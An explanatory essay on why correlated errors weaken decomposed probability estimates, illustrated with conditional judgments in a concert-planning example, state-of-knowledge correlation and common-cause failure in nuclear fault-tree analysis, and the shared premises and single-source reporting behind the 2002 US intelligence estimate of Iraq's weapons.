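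Even the worst case here is mild compared with that of a product of four factors. As in any weighted average, an error shared by both conditional probabilities shifts the answer by the same amount. An equal error in P(B) adds to this only in proportion to the difference between the conditional probabilities. If the organiser puts all three judgments 0.1 too high, she gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 instead of 0.6. Because the conditional probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the answer can't be wrong by more than twice an error that all three judgments share.

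A simulation can show what follows from assumed errors, but not how large people's errors are. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues used one in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* to compare direct and decomposed judgments of the probability that an opponent will attack. In the decomposed version, the defender judges the attacker's preferences and how likely the attacker thinks he is to succeed, then works out what the attacker would choose. They assumed a variance of about 0.056 for the direct probability and found a variance of about 0.000022 for the decomposed one.

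This enormous difference comes from the simulation's design rather than from better judgment. The decomposed probability of an attack on an undefended target was about two-thirds, and the researchers computed each estimate of it from 10,000 random draws. Sampling noise alone would give such an estimate a variance of (2/3 × 1/3) / 10,000, or 0.000022. So the simulation compared a wide range of possible human answers with sampling noise, which would shrink further with more draws. It left out any error in the defender's view of the attacker, so it couldn't show the effect of a misconception. Ríos Insua and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that costs more probably also promises the attacker a larger benefit, a kind of dependence they set aside for simplicity.

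### Experiments with general-knowledge questions

In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) ran two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. They compared probabilities judged directly with probabilities calculated from the judged probability of a related event and the judged probabilities conditional on whether it occurred. They measured reliability by giving the questionnaire again and checking how well the answers agreed. They measured accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule, which penalises a probability by the square of its distance from the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if false).

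Conditioning improved reliability and accuracy. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic, which reduces random errors in people's responses and makes their probabilities less extreme. A weighted average of two conditional probabilities can't be higher than both of them, so an answer of 0.95 requires at least one conditional probability of 0.95 or higher.

Neither effect requires anyone to give up a false belief. Suppose a student directly assigns a probability of 0.95 to a statement that is false. Her penalty is 0.95², or about 0.90. If conditioning brings her to 0.7, the penalty falls to 0.49, although she still thinks the statement is more likely true than not. For a true statement, the same move raises her penalty from 0.0025 to 0.09. Averaged over many questions, moving from 0.95 to 0.7 improves her score if more than about 17.5% of the statements she rates at 0.95 are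 false, even if she never learns which ones.

A useful test would pull direct judgments towards 0.5 by simple arithmetic and compare their scores with those of conditioned judgments. If the adjusted judgments scored as well, the benefit would come from moderation, which can be achieved more simply than by splitting the question. If conditioned judgments still scored better, this would suggest that thinking through the conditions brings in knowledge that people had neglected.

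The experiments also used questions with settled answers, and a related event may be harder to find when the question is about an uncertain future. There is only weak evidence that multiplying several probabilities together improves forecasts of yes-or-no events, according to a summary in the discussion of *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*. Those forecasts combine probabilities by a different rule, so their record is only indirect evidence against conditioning.

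### Why reliability can improve while a misconception remains

Reliability is how closely a person's repeated judgments agree with each other. If the organiser believes in both March and April that the band has a large local following, her answers may agree closely and both be wrong. In the psychometric model, this constant belief is part of her true judgment, so it appears in neither her random errors nor the correlation between them.

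Suppose the belief makes both conditional probabilities 0.15 too high every time, so that the recombined answer is also 0.15 too high. If her direct answer has the same bias and a random error of 0.1, its root mean squared error is 0.180. Conditioning with independent random errors reduces the random part by 19%, to 0.081, but reduces the root mean squared error by only 5%, to 0.171. Even with no random error, her answer would still be 0.15 too high.

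This matters most when people's answers are already repeatable. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes and over time* (1993) separated random changes from systematic ones, such as those due to practice. People gave reliable probabilities with all three methods of asking, but their stated probabilities fell slightly over time as they became less overconfident. Such a drift lowers reliability between sessions even though the judgments improve.

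The result also depends on how one measures reliability. Cho asked people to evaluate six hypothetical jobs in two identical sessions two weeks apart. They rated the jobs at four levels of detail, from one overall rating to ratings on twelve attributes. The average absolute difference between the two sessions' scores fell significantly as the number of attributes increased, but their correlation did not change significantly. Cho concludes that decomposition may not make the order of people's preferences more consistent.

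A possible explanation is that a weighted average of many ratings pulls every job's score towards the middle, which would shrink the differences between sessions but also those between good and bad jobs. Conditioning also makes probabilities less extreme, so it may have a similar effect. A researcher who wants to know whether people have become more consistent should therefore check whether their answers still distinguish true statements from false ones as well as before.

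### How many conditions to use

The organiser could divide the weather into more than two conditions, such as sunshine, cloud, light rain and storms. If the conditions are equally likely and the conditional probabilities have independent errors of 0.1, those errors contribute 0.071 to the error in her overall estimate with two conditions and 0.032 with ten. At a correlation of 0.8, the contribution falls only from 0.095 to 0.091, and no number of conditions can bring it below 0.089. She would also have to judge the probabilities of more conditions, and those judgements have errors too.

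*On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (Mosleh and Bier, 1992) observed that analysts had largely used their own judgment to decide how far to decompose an estimate, although this choice can change the result considerably. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (Andradóttir and Bier, 1997) then examined how many conditions to use when estimating any uncertain quantity. The forecaster judges the quantity's average value under each condition and weights it by the condition's probability.

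Earlier analyses had assumed that adding conditions changes neither how informative the conditions are nor how precisely people judge the probabilities and conditional averages. Andradóttir and Bier call this unreasonable, and for some of these properties mathematically impossible. For instance, the judged probabilities of the conditions must add up to 1, so a hundred of them can't all have a standard deviation of 0.1. Andradóttir and Bier therefore modelled how informativeness and precision might change as the number of conditions grows, focusing on the small numbers people would use in practice.

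Depending on the model, decomposition was never worthwhile, always worthwhile, or worthwhile only near the best number of conditions. The finding that it can always be worthwhile was new. These results don't support a general recommendation of, say, four conditions, because the right number depends on how quickly extra conditions stop giving the forecaster new information. The organiser might judge sales on sunny and rainy days quite differently, but she probably has no separate opinion about light and moderate rain. Splitting rainy days further would then mostly repeat the same estimate, including its error about the band.

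Finer splitting may also distort the weights. Cho describes a 1983 experiment by Weber on choosing cars, in which some people weighted "cost per mile" as one attribute and others weighted depreciation and yearly operating costs separately. The two parts together received significantly more weight than the single attribute. These weights measured importance rather than probability, but an organiser who lists drizzle, showers and storms separately might similarly give rain too much total weight.

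### Asking the same person again

Other experiments give evidence on how far one person's errors repeat when they answer the same question twice. Because the answers are not to different parts of an estimate, the gains in accuracy come from averaging. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. They then asked for an unexpected second guess, either immediately or three weeks later.

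Vul and Pashler found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. They estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a second guess three weeks later about a third as much. If one person's two guesses are therefore worth about 1.1 people's guesses when the second is immediate and 1.33 when it comes three weeks later, the effective-number formula gives error correlations of about 0.8 and 0.5. These correlations cover only the part of the error that differs between people, not misconceptions that everybody holds.

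Waiting a long time or changing premises can make a person's second guess less dependent on the first. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked people to date historical events. They then told one group to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether it was too early or too late, and make a new estimate on that basis. Averaging the two answers reduced the error by about 4% in this group and by almost nothing among people who just guessed again. Averaging one person's first answer with another person's reduced it by about 7%.

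So questioning the premises gave over half the benefit of consulting someone else, although that benefit was small. None of these figures gives the correlation between the errors in two conditional probabilities. But "will it sell out if it's dry?" and "will it sell out if it's wet?" are almost the same question, and the organiser would answer one right after the other. Her two errors may therefore be correlated more like those of a first guess and an immediate second guess than like those of unrelated parts. A correlation of 0.8 would be enough to make conditioning slightly harmful in the concert example.

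Conditioning on the weather gives the organiser no reason to doubt her opinion of the band, but she could condition on whether that opinion is right. Suppose she puts the chance of selling out at 0.7 if she is right about the band's following and at 0.2 if she is wrong. The recombined probability is 0.65 if she is 90% sure of her opinion and 0.5 if she is 60% sure. This makes explicit the belief her other estimates depend on, but she still has to suspect that belief and judge how likely it is to be wrong.

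## Reactor risk analysis: one failure-rate estimate used for many components

Reactor risk analysts often know that several of their component estimates share an error, because they used the same number for all of them, whereas the concert organiser could only suspect that one belief had affected both of her conditional probabilities. A nuclear plant has many valves of the same type. If analysts use one set of data to estimate a single failure rate for that type, and the estimate is too low, it is too low for every valve.

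### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The accident is the top event, and the individual failures, such as a pump that doesn't start, are basic events. Gates connect the events. An "and" gate requires everything below it to fail, while an "or" gate requires only one failure.

A cooling system might have one pump and two parallel valves, either of which lets through enough water. Cooling fails if the pump fails or if both valves fail to open. The pump failure and the pair of valve failures are the system's minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that are enough to cause the top event, loss of cooling. When failures are rare, the probability of the top event is close to the sum of the cut sets' probabilities, and each cut set's probability is the product of its basic events' probabilities.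 If the pump fails once in 10,000 demands and each valve once in 1,000, the probability of losing cooling is about 0.0001 + 0.001², or 0.000101.

A model of a whole plant can have tens of thousands of cut sets. Its main result is usually the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core.

The formal definition in *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) treats all basic events as independent. The paper calls this a standard assumption, on the grounds that the gates capture all dependencies. But the assumption is about the equipment, and analysts' estimates of the failure probabilities can still depend on each other.

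### The state-of-knowledge correlation

Risk analysts call this dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation. Kim, Park and Jang (2014), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency*, credit Apostolakis and Kaplan with introducing it in their 1981 article "Pitfalls in Risk Calculations".

Suppose the two valves in the cooling system are of a new type. The analysts think there is a 90% chance that the design is good and fails once in 1,000 demands, and a 10% chance that it is poor and fails 20 times in 1,000. The mean failure probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029. Squaring this puts the chance that both valves fail at about 8 in a million.

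But both valves have the same design, so they are either both good or both poor. The correct calculation averages over those two cases, which gives 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.02², or about 41 in a million, nearly five times as much. Within each case the valves fail independently, and their failures are correlated only because the analysts don't know which case is true. If one valve fails, the analysts should suspect a poor design and raise their estimate for the other from 0.29% to 1.4%.

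The general result takes one line of algebra. Let λ be the uncertain failure rate, here the share of demands on which a valve fails to open, and let m be its mean. The variance of λ is the mean of (λ − m)², which multiplies out to the mean of λ² minus m². Therefore

mean of λ² = m² + variance of λ.

The left side is the correct chance that both valves fail, and m² is the naive product, so the naive product is too low unless the analysts know λ exactly. This is the usual effect of positive correlation when every event must occur, and here the events are failures.

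Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) work through this case with data from Apostolakis and Kaplan in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*. This is the latest revision of NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). Each valve's failure probability has a mean of 1.5 in 1,000, and the mean of its square is 6 in a million. Treating the two valves' failure probabilities as independent makes the mean probability that both fail too low by a factor of 2.7 and the variance of that probability too low by a factor of about 51.

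Analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed. They state its width as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the error factor is e^(1.645σ), and for n identical parts that must all fail

correct mean / naive product = e^(n(n − 1)σ²/2).

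The n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair multiplies the result by e^(σ²). With an error factor of 10, σ² is 1.96, so each pair contributes a factor of 7.1. The correct mean is about 7 times the naive product for two valves, 360 times for three and 130,000 times for four.

These large factors come from the upper tail of the distribution. With three valves, the analysts' distribution gives only a 2% chance that the true probability of a triple failure is as high as its mean. The median is the same with or without the correlation. The factor of 360 therefore reflects a small chance that the valves are very unreliable, and it depends on the shape the analysts chose for the upper tail, where they have little data.

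In a product, unlike a sum, correlation changes the mean as well as the range. This matters because most of the limits regulators apply to a plant's risk refer to the mean, as Drouin and colleagues explain.

### Common-cause failure

One physical event can also disable several parts at once. In *Dependent Failures*, Zio (2025) asks how many components, each with a failure probability of 0.2, an engineer must install in parallel to reduce a system's failure probability to about one in ten billion. If the components fail independently, the probability that all n fail is 0.2ⁿ, so the answer is 14 or 15. But if they all run on one power supply that fails with probability one in 100,000, the system's failure probability can't fall below that, however many components the engineer adds.

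Analysts can include a known shared power supply in the fault tree as a basic event. O'Connor notes in *The Danger of Common Cause Failure* that the term "common-cause failure" generally excludes functional dependencies of this kind. The term covers dependencies that the tree doesn't include explicitly, such as those between parts from the same manufacturer.

The simplest way to allow for these is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each part's failures have a common cause that disables every part in the group. If each of two valves fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

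((1 − β)p)² + βp.

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the probability that both valves fail is about one in 10,000, compared with one in a million if all failures were independent. Almost all of that probability comes from the common-cause term, so a third identical valve would barely reduce it.

The beta-factor model is crude because a common cause may disable only some of the parts. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes a more detailed model for three identical parts. Each part fails alone at rate q₁, each pair fails together at rate q₂, and all three fail together at rate q₃. Each part belongs to two pairs, so its total failure rate is q₁ + 2q₂ + q₃. The beta-factor model is the case where q₂ is zero.

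If the analysts learned the valves' exact failure rate, the state-of-knowledge correlation would disappear, but common-cause failure would still be possible, because a technician could misadjust both valves on the same afternoon. The two effects may also involve different groups of parts. Drouin and colleagues give an example in which the common-cause group contains the pumps of one system, while the correlated group contains every pump of that type in the plant. They want the model to include both effects, because allowing for one doesn't allow for the other.

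### How analysts include both effects

Analysts include common-cause failures in the fault tree as separate basic events, alongside the independent failures. They account for the state-of-knowledge correlation later, when they use simulation to estimate the uncertainty in the final result. In each run, the computer draws a value for every uncertain failure rate and calculates the core damage frequency. The average of the results over many runs gives the mean core damage frequency, and their spread shows the uncertainty.

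To include the correlation, analysts group the parts whose failure rates come from the same data. In each run, the computer draws one value per group and uses it for every part in the group. If it drew a separate value for each valve, an overestimate for one could offset an underestimate for another in the same group, which is impossible when both have the same failure rate. Parts of the same type don't always belong in one group. If a plant has separate records for two sets of valves, their estimates are correlated within each set but not between the sets.

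Leaving out the correlation can also remove accidents from the model. Because there are so many cut sets, analysts commonly discard those below some frequency, such as one in a billion per year. Suppose a cut set contains two identical valves with an error factor of 10, and its frequency calculated without the correlation is half that limit. The correct frequency is about 3.5 times the limit, but a later simulation can't restore the cut set once analysts have discarded it.

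### When the correction is negligible

For a whole plant, the correction is usually small. Choi (2018), in *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution*, tested it on a model with 24,083 minimal cut sets, of which 3,641 contained correlated parts. Including the correlation raised the core damage frequency by 0.9%, from 1.093 to 1.103 per million years. Choi used an exact formula because simulation results vary from run to run and may be biased. In a hundred simulations of 100,000 samples each, the means ranged from 1.071 to 1.142 per million years, so some runs came out lower than the uncorrected figure.

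EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from the US power industry's research institute, reports increases of less than 10% in several plant models. It also gives approximate limits for keeping the increase below 10%. The limits depend on the error factor and on the share of total risk from cut sets with correlated parts. The table lists these limits beside the factors from the lognormal formula.

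| Error factor | Correct mean / naive product, two parts | Largest share of risk, two parts | Correct mean / naive product, three parts | Largest share of risk, three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 18% | 3.8 | 3% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 8% | 18 | 1% |
| 10 | 7.1 | 2% | 360 | much less than 1% |

The limits follow roughly from the factors. If 2% of the estimated risk comes from pairs whose true probability is 7.1 times the estimate, the total rises by 0.02 × 6.1, or about 12%.

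Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, gives two reasons why the effect on the total tends to be small. Many different kinds of failure contribute to core damage, so correlated parts usually account for little of the risk. Also, as plants collect their own data, fewer parts share an estimate.

EPRI adds that common-cause terms are often larger than the correction. For example, suppose two valves each have a median failure probability of one in 10,000, an error factor of 10 and a β of 0.1. The correlation makes the independent part of the calculation seven times larger, but the common-cause term is so much larger that the chance of both valves failing rises by only about 1%.

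EPRI's main exception is the rupture of several valves that separate the reactor's high-pressure coolant from a low-pressure system. Kim and colleagues studied this accident for South Korea's standard reactor design. On the most important path, two identical motor-operated valves must rupture and a relief valve must fail to open. Existing risk assessments put the frequency at 1.77 in a billion per year. Including the state-of-knowledge correlation raised it to 506 in a billion, 286 times as high. That is almost half the total core damage frequency of the plant in Choi's example, although such an accident would not necessarily damage the core.

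This result depends heavily on the analysts' assumptions about the valves. They assumed an error factor of 50, and the lognormal formula gives 286 for two parts with that error factor. When Kim and colleagues used newer US data, which give the rupture rate a gamma distribution with an error factor of 18.8, the correlation raised the frequency by a factor of only 4.3. With a lognormal distribution and the same error factor, it would have raised the frequency by a factor of 24, so the result depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its error factor.

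The choice of data mattered more than the correlation. The frequency from the old data was about 1,400 times the frequency from the new data without the correlation, and about 92,000 times with it. An analyst who correctly accounts for the correlation but uses the wrong data can still be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

A correction that has little effect on a plant's total can still have a large effect on a particular decision. EPRI warns that the correction can matter much more when analysts estimate a change in risk, because the change may come from a few cut sets that contain correlated parts. It prefers to include the correlation in every simulation. The simpler calculation is acceptable if none of the dominant cut sets contains two parts with failure rates from the same data, but Drouin and colleagues point out that checking this can take as much work as including the correlation.

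### Dependence in the estimator's knowledge

Component estimates can share an error even when the components do not physically affect each other, as with the valves. Adding redundant valves of the same type reduces the risk by less than multiplying their estimated failure probabilities implies, because the analysts use the same estimate for each one. Better data on that type of valve would reduce the correlation without any change to the plant.

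Analysts can correct for this error because they know which data they used for each failure rate. The concert organiser has no record of the opinions behind her probabilities, so she can't easily tell which probabilities to treat as one estimate.

Even a complete record doesn't show whether the data are right. If the valves in the data set worked under milder conditions than those in the plant, the whole distribution may be too low, and drawing one value per group doesn't correct this. This is a particular concern for new reactor designs, which have no operating history. Drouin and colleagues suggest using data from existing plants or other industries and adapting them with expert judgment. An expert who misjudges the new conditions could introduce the same error into the failure rates of many parts, including parts whose original data were unrelated.

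## The 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons: separate judgments with a common premise

The parts of the October 2002 US intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons shared a premise, and several important judgments each rested on one informant or one kind of satellite image. Reactor analysts can list the failure rates they took from the same data, but readers of this estimate had no list of which parts relied on the same evidence.

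*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) is a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for it in September 2002, during the debate about going to war. The agencies had not previously written such an estimate on Iraq's weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a section of the committee's later report.

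The agencies divided the question into nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the means of delivering them. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The table compares their judgments with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the March 2003 invasion. It draws on the *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

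| Part | Judgment in October 2002 | Main evidence | Finding after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Attempts to buy aluminium tubes | No attempt to rebuild the programme after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants for making more | One informant, code-named Curveball | No stockpiles and no mobile plants |
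| Chemical | Iraq had restarted production and probably had 100 to 500 tonnes | Satellite images of tanker trucks | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of new production |
| Delivery | Iraq had missiles that broke a UN range limit, a few dozen Scud-type missiles, and drones probably intended for biological attack | Technical data on missiles, gaps in Iraq's accounts, and the history of its drones | The missiles did break the limit, but Iraq had no Scuds, and the drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |

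The conclusion that Iraq had at least one active nuclear, biological or chemical programme required only one of the first three judgments to be right. If each had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.8% with independent errors, but 20% if they were always wrong together. The three judgments therefore seemed to offer much more security than they did.

### The premise that Iraq had active programmes

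The agencies had good reason to be suspicious. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they had thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in 1995, Iraq admitted making about 30,000 litres. The agencies had also underestimated how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced.

By 2002 analysts were working from the hypothesis that Iraq still had hidden chemical and biological weapons and wanted to rebuild its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission considered the hypothesis reasonable, but found that analysts had come to presume it was true. In effect, they required evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

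The presumption affected even technical questions. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy a very large number of high-strength aluminium tubes. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

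The US Army's rocket experts told the CIA that the tubes were poor choices for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. The army's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied, but the agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The estimate treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how much Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 a tube for less precisely made tubes.

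Analysts also explained away contrary evidence. They called Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets a "cover story". When satellite images showed a wall across the route that mobile biological plants supposedly used, they speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. UN inspectors had searched for such plants for years without success, and the CIA wrote in a memorandum that this meant Iraq had hidden them well.

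This reasoning is inconsistent with the formula for conditional probabilities. Before a search, the probability that the plants exist must equal the average of the probabilities after a successful search and after a failed one, weighted by how likely each result is. If finding a plant would raise the probability, failing to find one must lower it, even if only slightly. Iraq's denials were weaker evidence, because a government would deny having weapons whether or not it had them. But a denial that is equally likely either way should leave the probability unchanged.

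A premise can also enter a calculation several times. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has active weapons programmes, or odds of 4 to 1. She then examines some tubes, some trucks and a drone, each of which is equally likely to turn up whether or not there are programmes. She should remain 80% sure. But suppose she assumes, because of her premise, that each item is for weapons, and then multiplies the odds by four for each one as if it were new evidence. She has then counted her original belief three more times, which raises the odds to 256 to 1, or 99.6%.

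Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that the Senate committee's inquiry similarly found that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by," the underlying intelligence. The committee blamed "groupthink" and concluded that the agencies had not used their own formal procedures for challenging assumptions.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The shared premise made analysts more willing to believe Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the DIA, but would not let American officers question him regularly. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA distributed almost 100 reports from him about mobile biological weapons plants.

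The estimate attributed the judgment about these plants to several sources, but three other informants had supplied only one report each. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts used it in the October estimate. Another informant took back his story in 2003.

Analysts checked Curveball's account and found it detailed, technically feasible and consistent with other intelligence, but an informed liar could have passed the same tests. In December 2002 a CIA officer argued that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to a particular site, not that he knew of any biological work there. She also suggested that he could have learned some of the details from public sources. Confirming such details adds little support for his main claim, because they could be true whether or not the plants existed.

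When CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. By then investigators had learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. He also said he had been at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

Some analysts had doubted that Iraq had large chemical stockpiles, but Curveball's reports of a hidden biological programme helped convince them that it was hiding a chemical one as well. A CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on confidence about biological weapons. The two judgments therefore appeared to support each other even though the biological one had influenced the chemical one.

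Secretary of State Colin Powell cited the mobile plants in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The CIA had relied mainly on Curveball for the claim, as the National Security Archive notes, but nobody told Powell about the doubts within the agency. That spring, troops in Iraq found two trailers that seemed to confirm the story. Curveball was shown photographs of them and identified parts that he said resembled those he had described. This confirmation, too, came from the same source as the claim. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

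### Why three reports may be worth one

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that mobile plants exist at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks an informant would report them with probability 0.6 if they exist and 0.15 if they don't. A report is four times as likely if the plants exist, so she multiplies the odds by four, following Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability. After one report, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%.

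Two more reports from independent informants would each multiply the odds by four again, raising them to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if those reports merely repeat what the first informant said, they would have arrived whether or not he was telling the truth, so the probability stays at 50%.

She may not know which case she is in. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all three reports come from one informant and a 90% chance that they are independent. The probability of receiving three reports is then

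if the plants exist: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.254

if they don't: 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15³ ≈ 0.018.

The reports now multiply the odds by about 14 instead of 64. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| Chance that all three reports have one source | Probability that the plants exist |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a small chance of a common source matters a lot, because three independent informants would rarely make the same false claim. If the plants don't exist, the three reports most likely came from a single source, even though the analyst initially gave this only a 10% chance.

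Repeated reports from one person can be useful, because they give a liar more chances to contradict himself and may contain details that somebody can check. But the number of reports is a poor guide to their value. The WMD Commission found the same problem in the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence articles that the president receives each morning. Frequent articles on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when all the reports behind them came from one source.

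### More photographs of the same trucks

For chemical weapons, the estimate relied mainly on satellite images of a distinctive type of tanker truck. Iraq had used these trucks to move chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. From March 2002, analysts saw what looked like a growing number of suspicious shipments at about 11 sites and took this as evidence that Iraq had restarted production.

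But the United States had also increased its satellite coverage of suspected weapons programmes in Iraq, and not all of the analysts knew this. Coverage more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, and expanded further over Baghdad and suspect sites in the same month that analysts began to see new activity.

Suppose the trucks are at a depot one day in ten. Ten photographs a month, taken on different days, will show them once on average, and 30 will show them three times, which could mislead analysts because nothing at the depot has changed. Where satellites had photographed a site regularly before, analysts could have compared the share of photographs that showed trucks. They couldn't do this for ammunition depots that nobody had previously connected with chemical weapons. One of the most important sites, the Al Musayyib barracks, had no regular coverage before March 2002.

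The WMD Commission said only that the increase "may have been due, at least in part," to the extra photographs, and that it could not rule out an effect on the judgment about chemical stockpiles. Its public account doesn't give the number of photographs or sightings, so readers can't calculate how much of the apparent growth was real. Assuming that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons was a separate mistake. Image analysts re-examined Al Musayyib after the war and concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance and supply.

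More frequent satellite photography can cause the same error at many sites at once. It can make several depots seem to become busier in the same spring, which looks like a national programme, especially to someone who already expects one.

### Building one judgment on another

The analysts then drew a series of conclusions from the trucks:

- The trucks indicated chemical weapons activity.
- There were so many shipments that the army must already have the weapons.
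- For the army to have them, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

The WMD Commission called this layering. Analysts based each conclusion on the previous one without carrying forward its uncertainty. If each of the three steps has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51%. An analyst who treats the earlier steps as settled counts only the last step's uncertainty and reports 80%.

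The conclusion could still be true if the argument failed, because Iraq might have restarted production without using those trucks. If there was a 20% chance of this when the argument failed, the total probability would be 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.2, or about 61%, and layering would have overstated it by about 19 percentage points.

The trucks also supported the claim that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. The claims of growing stocks and renewed production both depended on the same reading of the images, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The lower limit of the stockpile estimate, 100 tonnes, was the upper limit of a 1999 estimate, which analysts had based on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons.

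Analysts reasoned about the drones in a similar way. Iraq had admitted that it once planned to turn a MiG-21 jet into an unmanned aircraft for spreading biological agents. Analysts judged that a later project using a converted L-29 training jet had replaced it. After a crash set back the L-29 project in 2000, they inferred that new, smaller drones had replaced the L-29 and were probably also for biological weapons. Only one informant report said the small drones were for chemical or biological attack.

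### Where agencies disagreed

Some agencies disagreed with parts of the estimate. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed. The Air Force's intelligence director objected to the judgment about the drones because their small size suggested they were mainly for reconnaissance.

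The Department of Energy had strong technical grounds for its objection. Its laboratory found that centrifuges made from the tubes would be so inefficient that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to enrich enough uranium for one weapon a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, more than any country trying to develop nuclear weapons had ever run.

The department had rejected the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but it still agreed with that judgment. It relied on attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, the reassembly of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The equipment had other uses, and the reports of a uranium deal with Niger turned out to be based on forged documents. One of the department's analysts told the commission that the department "didn't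 want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

The State Department's bureau went further and said the evidence did not make a compelling case for a revived nuclear programme. But it too believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire the means to build them. The estimate's key judgments record no dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

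The judgment about missile ranges turned out better, though some of its details were wrong. The WMD Commission suggested that this was because analysts can often assess missiles from outside a country, using satellites and other technical means. It was harder to determine whether Iraq intended to use a drone for biological attack, so analysts had to rely more on informants and assumptions. Despite the missile evidence, analysts wrongly inferred elsewhere in the same section of the estimate that Iraq had kept some Scuds, based on gaps in its accounts.

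### Would better procedure have changed the conclusion?

The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the official inquiries in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) and argued that better procedure would have lowered the agencies' confidence more than it would have reversed their conclusion. For example, if the analyst who counts her premise four times counted it only once, her confidence would fall from 99.6% to 80%, but she would still believe that Iraq has active programmes.

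The WMD Commission said the belief that Iraq retained a chemical weapons capability was in many ways "the only sensible conclusion, given the evidence". It criticised the agencies for never seriously considering that Saddam might have destroyed his weapons, but conceded that studying his political situation would more likely than not have led the agencies to conclude that he had kept them.

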